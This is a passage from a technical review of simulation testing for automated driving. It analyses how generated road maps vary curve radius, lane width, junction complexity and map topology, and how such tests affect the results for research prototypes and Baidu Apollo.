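Konthala and colleagues also estimated passenger comfort from the car's forward and backward acceleration. They filtered the signal to frequencies between 1 and 32 Hz, calculated its root mean square, and compared the result with ISO's comfort scale. The scale runs from "not uncomfortable" (up to 0.314 m/s²) to "extremely uncomfortable" (above 2 m/s²). Where two categories overlap, they chose the worse one. Comfort improved slightly with a larger junction gap and was better in left turns than in right turns. The filter removes slow changes, such as steady braking over several seconds, so this measure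 mostly captures surging and shaking.

Left turns were more comfortable, which fits their wider arcs. At a 90° junction with a gap of 15 m and lanes 3.5 m wide, the generator's rule gives the left turn a radius of about 16.8 m and the right turn 13.3 m.

With the smallest gap in the range, 5 m, the same right turn would have a radius of about 3.3 m, too tight for an ordinary car. Konthala and colleagues mention no failed turns at the T-junction and report that the car kept to the centre of its lane. Either the car left its lane on the tightest maps without this affecting the scores, or the reported results did not include those maps.

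### The critical radius

For left curves, Konthala and colleagues identified a critical radius below which the function failed to complete its task. This radius depended strongly on lane width.

| Lane width | Critical radius | Speed at a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² | Sideways acceleration at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | about 86 m | 58 km/h | 2.2 m/s² |
| 3.75 m | about 118 m | 68 km/h | 1.6 m/s² |
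| 3.5 m | about 177 m | 83 km/h | 1.1 m/s² |

These curves are not difficult to drive. At 50 km/h, a car on the curve with a 177 m radius experiences only about a third of the reference lateral acceleration. Tyres on dry asphalt can provide roughly 8 m/s², enough to drive the same curve at about 135 km/h.

The critical radius doubled when the lane became half a metre narrower, which suggests that the car ran out of room. This is also evidence against a lack of grip as the cause. The grip a car needs depends on its speed and the radius of the curve, not on the lane markings, so a car that was too fast would have failed at about the same radius in every lane.

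The critical radii correspond to curvatures of 0.0116, 0.0085 and 0.0056 per metre, so each extra 25 cm of lane width lets the function handle about 0.003 per metre more curvature. A car would produce this pattern if it drifted from the lane centre by a distance proportional to the curvature, for example because its steering responded late at the start of the curve.

However, Konthala and colleagues report that the function consistently kept to the lane centre on curves. They do not describe what happened in the six failed runs. A run could also fail because the car stopped too early or drove past its destination, and overshooting was a common problem in this experiment too.

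The three critical radii are also rough estimates. They exceed the shortest tested radius, 50 m, by 36, 68 and 127 m, or 231 m in total. If the tested radii were evenly spaced and the function failed on every curve below the critical radius, six failures over that range mean the tested radii were about 40 m apart, so each critical value could be wrong by tens of metres.

Even so, the general finding that tight curves cause problems agrees with evidence from real cars. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) identifies curvature and lane markings as the main contributors to lane keeping failures.

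### Why left curves were harder

Geometry cannot easily explain the difference between left and right curves. In right-hand traffic, a car drives on the outer side of the road in a left curve and on the inner side in a right curve. If the radius refers to the middle of the road and lanes are 3.5 m wide, the car's path in a 100 m curve has a radius of about 102 m to the left and 98 m to the right. Left curves should therefore be slightly easier.

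The lane widths should also have favoured left curves. Konthala and colleagues used widths of 3.4 to 4.5 m for left curves and 3.0 to 4.0 m for right curves, and the function tended to perform better in wider lanes. With equal widths, the difference between left and right curves might have been even larger.

One possible explanation is the definition of success. A car that drifts outwards in a right curve enters the oncoming lane, which was empty in these tests, so it can still reach its destination. The same drift in a left curve takes it off the road. A function that steers equally badly in both directions would then fail only on left curves. This would explain the six failures, but not necessarily the lower average score, which also depends on acceleration and jerk.

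Another possible cause is an error that always shifts the car to the same side, either in the steering controller or in the conversion from OpenDRIVE to Lanelet2. If the converted lane lies slightly too far to one side, the car has less room on that side in every run.

Engineers could distinguish these explanations by mirroring the maps, including the side of the road the car drives on. If the failures move to right curves, the cause is the car's position on the road or the way the runs are scored. If they stay on left curves, something in the function or tool chain treats left and right differently.

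### Where the two experiments disagree

In the first experiment, the function drove curves with radii of 12 m in lanes 3.25 m wide, and Becker and colleagues mention no failures there. In the second, it failed on left curves with radii of up to 177 m in wider lanes. However, it completed much tighter left turns at junctions, so the critical radii cannot be a general limit on how tightly it can turn.

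At 50 km/h, a curve of 12 m radius would require a sideways acceleration of 16 m/s², far more than tyres can provide, so the function must have slowed down a lot in the first experiment. In the second, it may have entered the gentler curves faster and braked too late or too little, but Konthala and colleagues do not report its speed in these runs. They do write that it slowed down for curves on the complex road and accelerated rapidly afterwards.

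The experiments also used different simulators and road templates, and possibly different versions of the function, any of which could matter. Geller, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture*, ran one driver model in CarMaker, CARLA and a third simulator, openPASS. The model behaved similarly in all three, but they warn that differences in time steps and vehicle dynamics can affect the exact results, so comparisons between simulators need caution. Engineers could run a few of the failed CARLA curves in CarMaker to find out whether the simulator caused the disagreement in the Aachen results.

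The experiments also gave conflicting results on wide lanes. In the first, the function produced less sideways jerk in the narrower lanes, and in the second it scored better in the wider ones. Both results could be correct, because the first is for jerk on a curve of 50 m radius, while the second is an average of the acceleration and jerk scores on left curves of many radii. A car could make more small corrections in a wide lane and still be less likely to fail there.

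The lane-width result from the second experiment deserves more weight than the jerk result, which depends on 30 runs and was not visible in the overall comparison. Wider lanes were associated with both better scores and a smaller critical radius, with the three widths in the same order on both measures.

### What varying one parameter at a time can miss

The critical radii show that a safe value for one parameter can depend on another. A left curve of 100 m radius is acceptable with 4.0 m lanes but not with 3.75 m lanes, so an engineer who varied the radius only in 4.0 m lanes would have declared the curve safe. Konthala and colleagues found this dependence because they repeated the radius tests for three lane widths. The first experiment could not have revealed it because the lane width stayed at 3.25 m while the radius varied.

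On the complex road, many runs ended in crashes, especially with sharp curves and narrow lanes. Konthala and colleagues suspect the transitions between road elements as a cause, and these may also explain the repeated oscillations they observed. In a single-curve test, the car always starts on a straight road in a well-defined state, but a car reaching a curve after a junction may still be accelerating or correcting its position.

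The experiment lacks the control test needed to check this explanation. The curve in the complex road might be difficult even without the junction. To find out, engineers would have to drive each part separately, with the same dimensions, and then the combined road. If the car crashed only on the combined road, the transition would be the cause.

Testing combinations would not necessarily have taken more computing time. With 1,460 runs, an engineer could test every combination of 11 values each of radius, lane width and spiral length, which takes 1,331 runs. Pairwise testing, which the York experiment described below compares with other methods, would need far fewer runs.

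A different approach is to generate varied roads and analyse many features together afterwards. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (2026) relates the vehicle's steering to turn sharpness, curve variety and road length. Tests that challenged the vehicle effectively were more often on short roads, and a high spread of turning angles indicates a more complex road. This approach can find combinations of features that no engineer thought to try, but it makes the cause of an individual failure harder to isolate.

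### What the averages conceal

An average score can be good even when an individual run is bad. If nine runs score 1.2 and the tenth scores 0.3, the mean is 1.11, which counts as good in the first experiment. Averaging across indicators can also hide a bad score. A car that scores 0.9 on five indicators and 0.1 on sideways acceleration averages 0.77, higher than the mean of 0.737 for the curved road.

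The mean for the curved road also depends on how many of the runs were on left curves and how many on right curves. If it is a simple average over all runs, the reported values imply that about 57% were on left curves. With right curves only, the mean would have been 0.832, higher than that of the T-junction. The ranking of the two templates therefore reflects the mix of tests as well as their difficulty.

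A few failures barely change such averages. In a set of 500 runs, six that score 0 instead of 0.8 lower the mean by only about 0.01. A safety engineer would want to know how many runs failed, on which roads and in what way. Konthala and colleagues give the number of failed runs for the curved road, but for the complex road they write only that there were numerous crashes. Without the number of crashes and the number of runs on that template, readers can't calculate its failure rate.

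Both experiments also tested a single research prototype. Its problems with stopping at the destination appeared in both and probably have little to do with the road, but they lower the scores on every template and make the effect of the road harder to see. The results may not apply to a commercial function, whose developers would have tuned it over many more kilometres of driving.

### What followed

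SUNRISE, an EU research project on safety assurance for automated vehicles, funded the second experiment. The project ran from September 2022 to August 2025. CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results, lists its main outcomes as a method for selecting and rating scenarios, a recommended set of simulation tools, and a system that connects scenario databases. The CORDIS summary mentions no further experiments with varied roads.

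Testers describe a scenario with a few parameters to make it manageable, but this simplification may change the test result, a problem that also applies to road templates. In another SUNRISE study, *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) measured this effect using recorded traffic situations from German motorways, such as a car cutting in ahead. They simulated each situation as recorded and in simplified versions with only a few parameters, using four driver models and three failure criteria, and compared which runs failed. The choice of parameters changed the results significantly, and the size of the effect depended on the type of situation, the driver model and the criterion.

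The Aachen experiments lack a comparable check for roads. A template with one arc between two spirals describes an idealized curve, whereas a real curve may tighten halfway through or have an uneven lane width. Engineers could measure a real curve, fit the template to it, and have the function drive both versions. If the function failed only on the measured curve, the template would be missing something important.

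Geller and colleagues used the road generator again in 2026, this time to test a driver model that controls the surrounding cars in a simulation. They generated curves with radii of 70, 100 and 130 m and set the model's desired speed to 50 km/h. The model slowed down before the two tighter curves and accelerated again on the spiral at the exit. It kept its speed on the 130 m curve because at 50 km/h it slows down only for radii below 128 m. This threshold corresponds to a sideways acceleration of 1.5 m/s², half the reference value in the earlier experiments.

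Geller and colleagues also plotted the model's speed against its position on the road. The same plot for the six left curves where the prototype failed would show whether it had slowed down before reaching them.

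## Roads of graded complexity: the Xi'an experiment

The complex road in the second Aachen experiment joined only one junction and one curve, far fewer pieces of road than a real trip includes. In *Complexity controllable road network generation for virtual testing of autonomous driving*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) joined up to 22 pieces into one network, graded the networks by difficulty and had a simulated car drive on them. Most of the authors work at Chang'an University in Xi'an, and the pieces come from a map of that city.

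The Xi'an method builds road networks from pieces with fixed dimensions. It varies which pieces a network contains and how they connect, whereas the Aachen generator varies the dimensions of a road.

### Road elements from a city map

Zhu and colleagues call the pieces road elements and distinguish five types: merges, diverges, T-junctions, crossroads and stretches without a junction. These occur on four classes of road, and the useful combinations give 22 elements.

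Each element is a centre point with arms, and each arm has a length and an angle to its neighbour. The angles come from OpenStreetMap, which is less precise than the map used for Berlin, but centimetre errors matter less for angles than for lane widths. The area inside Xi'an's ring expressway contains 21,078 merges, diverges and T-junctions and 11,665 crossroads. For each element, Zhu and colleagues grouped the measured angles and used the centre of the group. Where two trunk roads cross, for example, the angles are 81°, 87°, 93° and 99°. These networks contain no crossroads with a 45° angle, which gave the Aachen prototype its sharpest turns.

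Each arm must be long enough for the car to reach a test speed and hold it for two seconds, and must provide the sight distance that Chinese road design rules require. On a trunk road, the car accelerates from 40 to 60 km/h at 1.1 m/s², which takes about 70 m. Holding 60 km/h for two seconds takes another 33 m. The arm therefore needs about 103 m, which is more than the required sight distance of 75 m. The published value is 102.5 m.

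| Road class | Speed at the ends of an element | Test speed | Arm length at a junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressway | 60 km/h | 80 km/h | No junctions |
| Trunk road | 40 km/h | 60 km/h | 102.5 m |
| Feeder road | 20 km/h | 40 km/h | 64.5 m |
| Internal road | 0 km/h | 20 km/h | 24.8 m |

### Counting the points where paths conflict

Traffic engineers have long counted the conflict points of a junction, the places where two streams of traffic merge, split or cross. Zhu and colleagues measure an element's complexity by this count. One example is a crossroads of two trunk roads with two lanes in each direction, where the left lane of each approach leads straight on or left and the right lane leads straight on or right.

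- Diverging points: four paths leave the two lanes of each approach, so paths split twice per approach and 8 times in total.
- Merging points: four paths enter the two lanes of each exit, which gives another 8.
- Crossing points between straight paths: four paths run north–south and four run east–west, and they cross at 16 points.
- Crossing points between left turns and straight paths: each left turn crosses two oncoming paths and two paths from the left, and four left turns make 16.
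- Crossing points between left turns: each pair from neighbouring arms crosses once, which adds 4.

The sum is 8 + 8 + 36 = 52, the value Zhu and colleagues assign to this element. With one lane in each direction, the same method gives the standard counts of the US highway authority FHWA, which are 32 for a crossroads and 9 for a T-junction.

For a plain stretch with n lanes in one direction, the formula is 2(n − 1), because drivers can merge and split only by changing lanes. The published values do not fit this definition. A trunk road with two lanes each way should score 2 but is listed as 6, which the formula gives only if n counts the lanes in both directions.

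The count does not account for speed or shape. A T-junction scores 9 whether it joins two internal roads, where cars drive at 20 km/h, or two trunk roads, where they drive at 60 km/h. Rotating one road of a crossroads until the turns are too tight to drive does not change its score. Some results are also counterintuitive. The T-junction score rises from 9 to 11 if a trunk road meets a feeder road instead of another trunk road, because the side road has only one lane, which left and right turns have to share.

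All conflict points have equal weight, although *Conflict Points*, from the Texas transport department's (TxDOT) design manual, states that crossing points often lead to more severe collisions than merging and diverging points. It adds that a junction with more conflict points does not necessarily work worse, since the points may be further apart.

Other measures include road shape. *Diverse Complexity Measures for Dataset Curation in Self-driving* (2021) also counts how often other lanes cross a driving path, but has separate measures for the shape of the path and for hills. Yue, Jia and Li, in *Autonomous Driving Open Road Complexity Classification*, sort test roads in Beijing into five levels by combining road features with traffic flow and safety events. Combining several factors into one score requires someone to choose weights. The conflict count avoids this, and anyone with a drawing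 of the junction can check it.

### Packing the elements together

A network's complexity is the sum of the complexities of its elements and the roads that connect them. To reach a given level, the program picks a set of elements and then must lay them out so that no two roads overlap or cross by accident. Programs that build a map block by block do this by backtracking when a new block collides with an old one, which happens more often as the map grows.

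Chen, Arief and Zhao (2018), in *An "Xcity" Optimization Approach to Designing Proving Grounds*, treated the layout as a single optimisation problem. They wanted to fit as many useful road pieces as possible into a fenced test site and used software that searches for a provably best solution. The software took 0.17 seconds on average to place one piece, 2.9 seconds for two and 31 seconds for three. With more than four pieces, it found no valid layout after five hours. Each road segment has to avoid every segment of every other piece, so the number of conditions grows with the square of the number of segments.

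Zhu and colleagues give up the guarantee of a best solution. Their program shifts and rotates the elements to make the sum f = f₁ + f₂ + f₃ as small as possible. The term f₁ is the relative error in the lengths and angles of the elements, f₂ is the total length of the connecting roads, and f₃ is a large penalty for every overlap or unwanted crossing. They tried three search methods:

- Particle swarm optimisation moves 200 candidate layouts at once. Each candidate drifts towards the best layout it has had so far and towards the best that any member of its swarm has found. There are 500 swarms, and each connects the elements in a different order.
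- Simulated annealing changes a layout by small steps and sometimes accepts a worse one, which lets it escape from a dead end in the search.
- The Monte Carlo method, included for comparison, makes random changes and keeps only improvements.

With 22 elements, particle swarm optimisation found a good layout within a few minutes, simulated annealing took about 8 hours, and the Monte Carlo method took more than 24 hours. Particle swarm optimisation is less reliable, however, as its results fell into three groups and only 64% reached the best one. Zhu and colleagues suggest running simulated annealing once to find a good value of f, then discarding the swarm results that miss it.

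These run times apply to this way of describing a road. *Elite Lanes* (Morys-Magiera, Długosz and Skruch, 2026) built networks from square tiles, and particle swarm optimisation was among the slowest methods and produced some of the least varied networks. A swarm moves through a continuous space, which suits road pieces that can slide and rotate freely. With tiles, the method first has to translate the swarm's movements into a choice between a few fixed shapes.

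After the search, the program connects some of the road ends that are still open, replaces the straight connections with curves, adds lanes and writes an OpenDRIVE file. Zhu and colleagues made 15 sets of elements, ranging from 8 elements to all 22, and generated 100 networks from each set with each of the three methods. This gives 4,500 networks at 15 levels of complexity. The average complexity rises from about 38 at the lowest level to more than 364 at the highest. The six types of crossroads alone contribute 228 points at the highest level.

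The finished elements differ from their target dimensions by about 1.5% on average, so the search barely distorted the elements. This figure does not measure how closely the networks resemble Xi'an, because each target angle is already an average for the whole city.

### One and a half million drives on 15 networks

In the free-driving test, the car starts at a random road end and merges, turns, goes straight or makes a U-turn at random until it has visited every end of every element. It follows the speeds in the table above. Zhu and colleagues ran 100,000 drives for each level and recorded the mean speed and the uncomfortable time, the total time the car spent accelerating or braking beyond the limits in the ISO cruise control standard that the Aachen group also used.

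As complexity rose, uncomfortable time increased (correlation 0.838) and mean speed fell (correlation −0.886). Uncomfortable time grew slowly up to a complexity of about 260 and sharply beyond that. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the control software becomes less robust on complex networks, and that complexity can therefore be used to measure how demanding a test is.

The number of drives makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Zhu and colleagues drove on one randomly chosen network per level, so they used 15 of the 4,500 networks. Their confidence interval for the correlation with discomfort, from 0.572 to 0.945, is what the standard formula gives for 15 data points. The 100,000 drives per level show how much the result depends on the random route through one network, but not how much networks of the same level differ. If the levels are about evenly spaced, the sharp rise above 260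 is based on about five networks, and one awkward layout among them could account for much of it. Ten networks per level with 10,000 drives each would have taken about as much computing time and shown how much networks of the same level differ.

### Is it complexity or just a longer drive?

The car also drives further on the more complex networks. Complexity and distance have a correlation of 0.992, so in this experiment they are almost the same variable. Uncomfortable time is a running total, so it grows with the length of the drive even if the road never gets harder.

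Given the published correlations of complexity with distance (0.992) and with discomfort (0.838), the correlation between distance and discomfort must lie between 0.76 and 0.90. Distance alone therefore predicts discomfort about as well as complexity does, and possibly better.

Uncomfortable time also depends on driving time. Suppose a car's ride is uncomfortable for 2% of the drive on any road. If the distance doubles and the mean speed falls from 12 to 8 m/s, the drive takes three times as long and uncomfortable time triples, although the car performs no worse. Zhu and colleagues could have removed this effect by dividing uncomfortable time by driving time.

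Distance cannot fully explain the discomfort, because it grows almost linearly with complexity while discomfort rises increasingly steeply. Something else must change at the higher levels. It may be the driving software, as Zhu and colleagues believe, but aspects of the test procedure could also be responsible.

The scripted test speeds partly explain the correlation of −0.886 between network complexity and mean speed. The simplest networks consist mostly of expressways and trunk roads, where the car drives at 60 to 80 km/h. More complex networks add junctions and slower roads with test speeds of 40 or 20 km/h, so even a perfect controller would have a lower mean speed on them. To isolate the controller's effect, engineers would have to compare the speed it drove with the scripted speed.

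The script may also cause some of the hard braking. An arm of a trunk road junction is just long enough for the car to reach 60 km/h and hold it for two seconds. The script then requires 40 km/h at the start of the next arm, but braking gently at 1.4 m/s² would take another 55 m. At every junction, the car therefore has to cut the two seconds short or brake harder.

Dead ends are another possible explanation. The largest networks have 14 on average, because the search leaves about a fifth of all road ends unconnected. The car has to stop and turn round at each one, which adds braking that few drivers in Xi'an would experience.

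Conflict points describe where vehicles could hit each other, but Zhu and colleagues mention no other vehicles in the free-driving test. The 36 crossing points of a trunk road crossroads don't make driving harder for a car that has the junction to itself. Such a car still has to handle the turn, but the count of conflict points doesn't measure how tight the turn is. A fair test of the measure would add traffic and compare networks of equal length that differ in complexity, for instance one with many T-junctions and another with fewer crossroads.

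The Aachen experiments left open whether the transition from one road element to the next causes failures. The networks could also help answer this, since each contains dozens of transitions. However, Zhu and colleagues publish totals for whole networks, which do not show where the ride became uncomfortable. Recording discomfort separately for each element and each connecting road would make it possible to find weak spots from the same drives.

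### Shorter routes than in the real city

Real cities have long stretches of road where little happens, and a test on generated roads can leave these out. To measure how much this shortens the route, Zhu and colleagues also had the car drive on a map of Xi'an under the same conditions and compared generated and real routes that pass through the same kinds of element. The generated routes were 32.4% shorter on average.

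| Length of the route | Distance saved |
|---|---|
| One hop from an element to the next | about 80% |
| More than 16 hops | about 17% |
| Average over 1 to 23 hops | 32.4% |

These networks are meant for long, continuous driving, so the 17% saving is the more useful figure. At that saving, a car meets about 1.2 times as many elements per kilometre as in Xi'an, compared with five times as many at a saving of 80%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to the real roads, which do not have to meet the test's length rules and often have short arms and closely spaced junctions. On some routes, the real roads were more compact than the test networks.

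Planning the car's route might save more distance than improving the map. A car that turns at random repeats many roads before it reaches the last one. *Automatic Synthetic Road Network Drivability Evaluation* (2026) converts a generated network into a graph and solves the Chinese Postman Problem on it, finding the shortest round trip that uses every road at least once. Random driving lets the car meet the elements in many different orders, but a test that only needs to visit each element could do without this.

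### The lane-change test

Zhu and colleagues also used a generated road for a test with traffic, in which another car drives ahead in the left lane of an expressway and cuts into the lane of the car under test. They measure the danger by the time to collision when the other car cuts in, which is the distance between the cars divided by the speed at which that distance shrinks. Nine times to collision from 0.5 to 30 seconds and twelve speeds of the other car give 108 scenarios. They ran 100 variants of each, for a total of 10,800 runs.

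When the driving software took control only at the moment of the cut-in, it avoided a collision in 77% of the runs with 0.5 seconds to collision and in more than 90% of those with 1.5 seconds or more. Even with 30 seconds to collision, about 24 of 1,200 runs (2%) ended in a crash.

Giving the software control 3 seconds before the predicted collision raised its success rate in the 0.5-second scenarios to 94%, but giving it control 5 seconds before brought no further gain. In the remaining crashes, the cars were next to each other, nearly parallel, and their sides touched. Time to collision doesn't account for sideways movement, which may explain the crashes at 30 seconds. A car that is 1 m ahead and only 0.03 m/s slower is also about 30 seconds from a collision by this measure, yet there is no room to change lanes.

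In most scenarios, the simulated car's peak braking was 19 to 20 m/s², more than twice what tyres can provide on dry asphalt. A real car would slow down less quickly, so some of the crashes that the software avoided in the simulation would probably happen on a road.

All these runs used the same kind of road, a plain two-lane expressway stretch with a complexity of 2. The failures come from the speed, distance and timing of the other car, and an ordinary motorway map would probably have exposed them just as well. The test confirms that the generated files work in a simulator with traffic, but it does not provide evidence that varied roads reveal more faults.

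### Limits of the method

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their elements, which cover 93% of the intersection types inside the ring expressway, leave out roundabouts, interchanges and junctions with more than four arms. These are rare and vary too much for a standard model. Roundabouts would be an interesting case for the conflict count, because by this measure they are easier than T-junctions, although the car has to steer through several curves in a row. *C62 Guidance*, from the North Carolina transport department (NCDOT), lists only 8 conflict points between vehicles at a roundabout, a quarter of the number at an ordinary crossroads.

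Zhu and colleagues assume in their count that everyone follows the rules, so they leave out wrong-way drivers, reversing cars and pedestrians who cross where they should not. The count also covers only the road itself, and they leave roadside objects, temporary changes and the behaviour of other traffic to later work. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), a different group at Jilin University, score complexity across all six layers of a scenario in *Continuous test scenario complexity evaluation method for automated driving vehicles*, and weight each element by its effect on perception, decision-making and control.

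The most serious limit for testing road shape is the conversion of the city map into elements. Zhu and colleagues reduce each real road to straight lines and later rebuild it with standard lanes. They acknowledge that this removes the original road's curvature, sudden changes in the number or width of lanes, and non-parallel lanes. In the second Aachen experiment, the combination of curve radius and lane width decided whether the car completed a left curve.

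## Maps that exercise every driving mode: tests of Baidu Apollo

The Aachen and Xi'an experiments describe a map by the dimensions of its roads or by its conflict points. Testers who can read a driving function's source code can also record which parts of the program run as the car drives through a map. Coverage then means the share of the program, or of the map's junction types, that the tests have exercised, rather than the share of parameter values. Much of this research uses Baidu's Apollo because its code is open and its planner, which decides where the car drives and how fast, handles different situations in separate modes.

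### How Apollo's planner works

In each planning cycle, Apollo's planner selects the driving mode that fits the car's position, its destination, and the lights and signs nearby. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 modes in Apollo 7.0, including lane following, stopping at a stop sign, crossing at a traffic light, pulling over and parking.

Each mode has stages that run in a fixed order. For a right turn at a traffic light, the car stops at the line, creeps into the junction and then drives through. Each stage runs a series of smaller tasks to calculate the path and speed.

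Testers have several measures of how much of this program their maps exercise. Line coverage counts the lines of code that ran at least once, and function coverage counts the functions. Decision coverage is stricter because the tests must produce every outcome of a decision, such as both yes and no. Testers can also record which stages the planner entered and in what order.

### Testing one route or lane from each class

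The project page *topology coverage* reports that over 90% of the routes in a simulator map of San Francisco have similar roads and junctions. Each route starts on one road, crosses a single junction and ends on another road. If testers drive every route, most runs repeat earlier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that if they choose routes at random, they may need a very large number of runs to reach a rare feature such as a roundabout.

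*Route coverage testing for autonomous vehicles via map modeling* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents CROUTE, a method that sorts routes into classes. Two routes belong to the same class if their junctions connect the roads in the same way and have the same lights, signs and crosswalks, and if the routes require the same number of lane changes before and after the junctions. Route coverage is the share of classes that the tests have driven. On a section of San Francisco, the method found six types of problem in Apollo, including failing to change lanes and getting stuck at a stop sign.

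CROUTE tests whether Apollo can follow a route. The same group developed ATLAS to test how Apollo avoids collisions, and Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Systematic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Map Topology-Based Scenario Classification*. A junction has a short lane for each way through it, and ATLAS classifies these lanes by the other lanes that cross or join them. It numbers the roads counter-clockwise from the one on which the car arrives. For each lane that crosses or joins the car's lane, it records the roads where that lane begins and ends.

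At a crossroads with one lane in each direction, a car driving straight on has six conflicting lanes:

- the two straight lanes of the cross street
- the left turn of oncoming traffic
- the left turns from both side roads
- the right turn from the road on the right

A car turning right conflicts with traffic from only two lanes, the straight lane from its left and the oncoming left turn, which both lead into the road it is entering. Lanes with the same set of conflicts form a class, even if they belong to different junctions. Tang and colleagues expect a car to need similar manoeuvres on all lanes in a class, because other vehicles can hit it from the same directions.

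The San Francisco map has 686 junction lanes with conflicts, which fall into 34 classes. ATLAS tests one lane from each of 13 classes, which Tang and colleagues say subsume the other 21. They don't define "subsume", but it probably means that the conflicts of a tested class include those of an untested one. In the example above, the straight lane would then stand in for the right turn. This is reasonable for collisions, but the test would leave out the right turn's tighter curve, which is harder to steer.

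On each selected lane, the program varies the car's starting position and the speeds of the other vehicles. It uses a genetic algorithm, a form of search-based testing that keeps the tests in which the vehicles came closest and alters them further. The algorithm took 95.7 tests on average to find a problem, compared with 135.0 for random values. At one minute per test, searching all 686 lanes would take 45.6 days, while searching the 13 selected lanes takes about 21 hours.

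ATLAS found nine types of problem in Apollo 6.0. In some runs, the car braked too gently in an emergency, tried to overtake when it should have yielded, or mispredicted another vehicle's path. In others, it and other vehicles blocked each other, or it stopped permanently behind an accident inside the junction. All nine problems involve other vehicles, so ATLAS uses the road mainly to create different kinds of traffic conflict.

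### Are the members of a class really alike?

Tang and colleagues defend their lane classes by showing that the problems differ between them. For example, wrongly switching from yielding to overtaking was common in two classes, and wrong predictions were common in another. However, they tested only one lane per class, so the differences might come from the individual lanes. They repeated each search 16 times, for a total of 208 searches. If they had instead searched 16 different lanes in each class that was large enough, they could have checked whether lanes in the same class cause the same problems.

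This is doubtful for steering, because the classes ignore the junction's shape. In the Aachen maps, a sharp turn has a much smaller radius than a gentle one with the same junction gap, so the car has to take it more slowly. ATLAS still puts both in one class if the same roads meet in the same order.

Testers can avoid this problem by varying the shape within each class, as Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2023) did for motorway interchanges in *FLYOVER*. They took 39 interchanges in Hangzhou from a map and sorted them into 21 classes by how the roads and ramps connect. Within each class, they varied the number of lanes from three to five, the ramp slope from 1% to 5%, and the minimum ramp radius over eight values.

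For an interchange with four roads and four ramps, this gives about 207 million combinations. Pairwise testing reduced these to 1,443 interchanges, with 50 to 77 in each class. Zhou and colleagues tested a traffic simulator's built-in control and the fuel-saving controller of Alibaba's automated trucks on these interchanges, and found that throughput and fuel consumption varied. Because the maps include slopes, they can also help expose a weakness that the flat Aachen maps cannot.

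### FEAT2MAP: eight junctions in place of 91

Instead of selecting junctions from a large map, testers can build a small map that contains one junction of each kind. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Map Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing*, do this with a program called FEAT2MAP. It describes a junction by four features:

- the number of roads
- the angles of the roads
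- the type of control, which can be traffic lights, stop signs or neither
- whether it has crosswalks

The program reads these features from an existing map and, for the angles, stores the smallest and largest values. In San Francisco, the second road of a three-way junction lies between about 61° and 126°, measured from the direction of the grid. Junctions there have three or four roads, traffic lights or stop signs, and crosswalks or none. FEAT2MAP builds one junction for each of the eight combinations and draws its angles at random from the stored range.

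It then places the junctions on a grid of points 100 m apart, putting each one at the free point where it can connect to the most neighbours. All roads are two-way and the car may turn in every direction, so a T-junction has six possible movements and a crossroads has twelve. The eight junctions have 72 movements in total, while the San Francisco map has 868 junction lanes.

Tang and colleagues generated three such maps, and a fourth that combined features of the San Francisco map and two other simulator maps. They drove Apollo 7.0 on all four and counted the lines of planner code that ran.

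| Map | Junctions | Lines of planner code run |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 91 | 8,275 |
| Generated map 1 | 8 | 8,232 |
| Generated map 2 | 8 | 8,205 |
| Generated map 3 | 8 | 8,238 |
| Generated from three maps | 12 | 8,236 |

Driving through the eight junctions ran more than 99% of the lines of planner code that were run at San Francisco's 91 junctions. Many junctions on the San Francisco map added no new lines, whereas every junction on the small maps added some. Tang and colleagues do not give the planner's total number of lines, so the share left untested cannot be calculated from these figures.

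The lines of code that ran only on the San Francisco map handle errors in the map file, such as crosswalks without an identification number. People made these errors when they drew the map. A generated map has none, so it cannot test how the planner handles them, although driving functions will also encounter faulty maps on real roads. Testers could deliberately add such errors to a generated map.

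The planner also entered the same stages on the large map and the three small ones.

| Mode | Stages | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Lane following | One stage | Yes |
| Traffic light, protected crossing | Approach, cruise | Yes |
| Traffic light, unprotected left turn | Approach, creep, cruise | Yes, with and without creeping |
| Stop sign | Approach, stop, creep, cruise | Yes |
| Traffic light, unprotected right turn | Stop, creep, cruise | No |

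Apollo enters its right-turn mode only when the light is red, and in these tests the light was always green. A better map would not have triggered the mode, because the map does not set the colour of the lights.

The fourth map added junctions without lights or signs, but the number of lines hardly changed because Apollo crossed these junctions in its lane-following mode. Kim and colleagues, however, list a separate mode for such junctions in the same version of Apollo and included it in their tests. The junctions on the generated map probably did not meet that mode's entry condition. Testers who looked only at the map would have assumed they had covered the mode.

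Code coverage also depended little on the shape of the road in the three small maps. These maps contain the same eight combinations with different random angles, yet their line counts differ by at most 33. Tang and colleagues attribute most of that difference to two faults in the planner, which triggered different error-handling code depending on where they occurred. In one, the planner failed to produce a path during a turn at a junction. In the Aachen experiments, by contrast, changing the junction angle clearly affected how smoothly the car drove.

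FEAT2MAP could not have measured such an effect. Its tests had no other traffic and used Apollo's built-in simulation mode. Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2024) criticise this mode in *DriveTester* because it does not model the vehicle's dynamics. Without dynamics, a simulated car can follow a curve that is too tight for a real one. Many researchers turned to the built-in mode because LGSVL, the simulator used in the CROUTE and ATLAS tests, was discontinued in 2022.

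### RoadGen: joining parameterised road components

FEAT2MAP varies only junctions, whereas RoadGen, Yang and colleagues' generator, also varies the roads between them. RoadGen's eight types of component are straight roads, curves, changes in the number of lanes, forks, T-junctions, crossroads, U-shaped roads and roundabouts. Yang and colleagues wrote 242 templates for these components, with one to six lanes and different types of lane markings. The templates leave the length, lane width and direction of each component variable, as well as the shape of curves.

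RoadGen starts with the template it has used least. At an open end of this component, it tries the templates that fit, again starting with the least used, and discards any that would overlap with the map. It leaves some ends open at random so that the maps differ in structure. It stops when the map has the required number of components or no open ends remain.

The program then removes duplicate maps. It represents each map as a graph, with components as nodes and joints as edges. A component counts as repeated if each of its joints, such as a crossroads next to a curve, also occurs in the other map. The similarity of two maps is their combined number of repeated components divided by their combined number of components.

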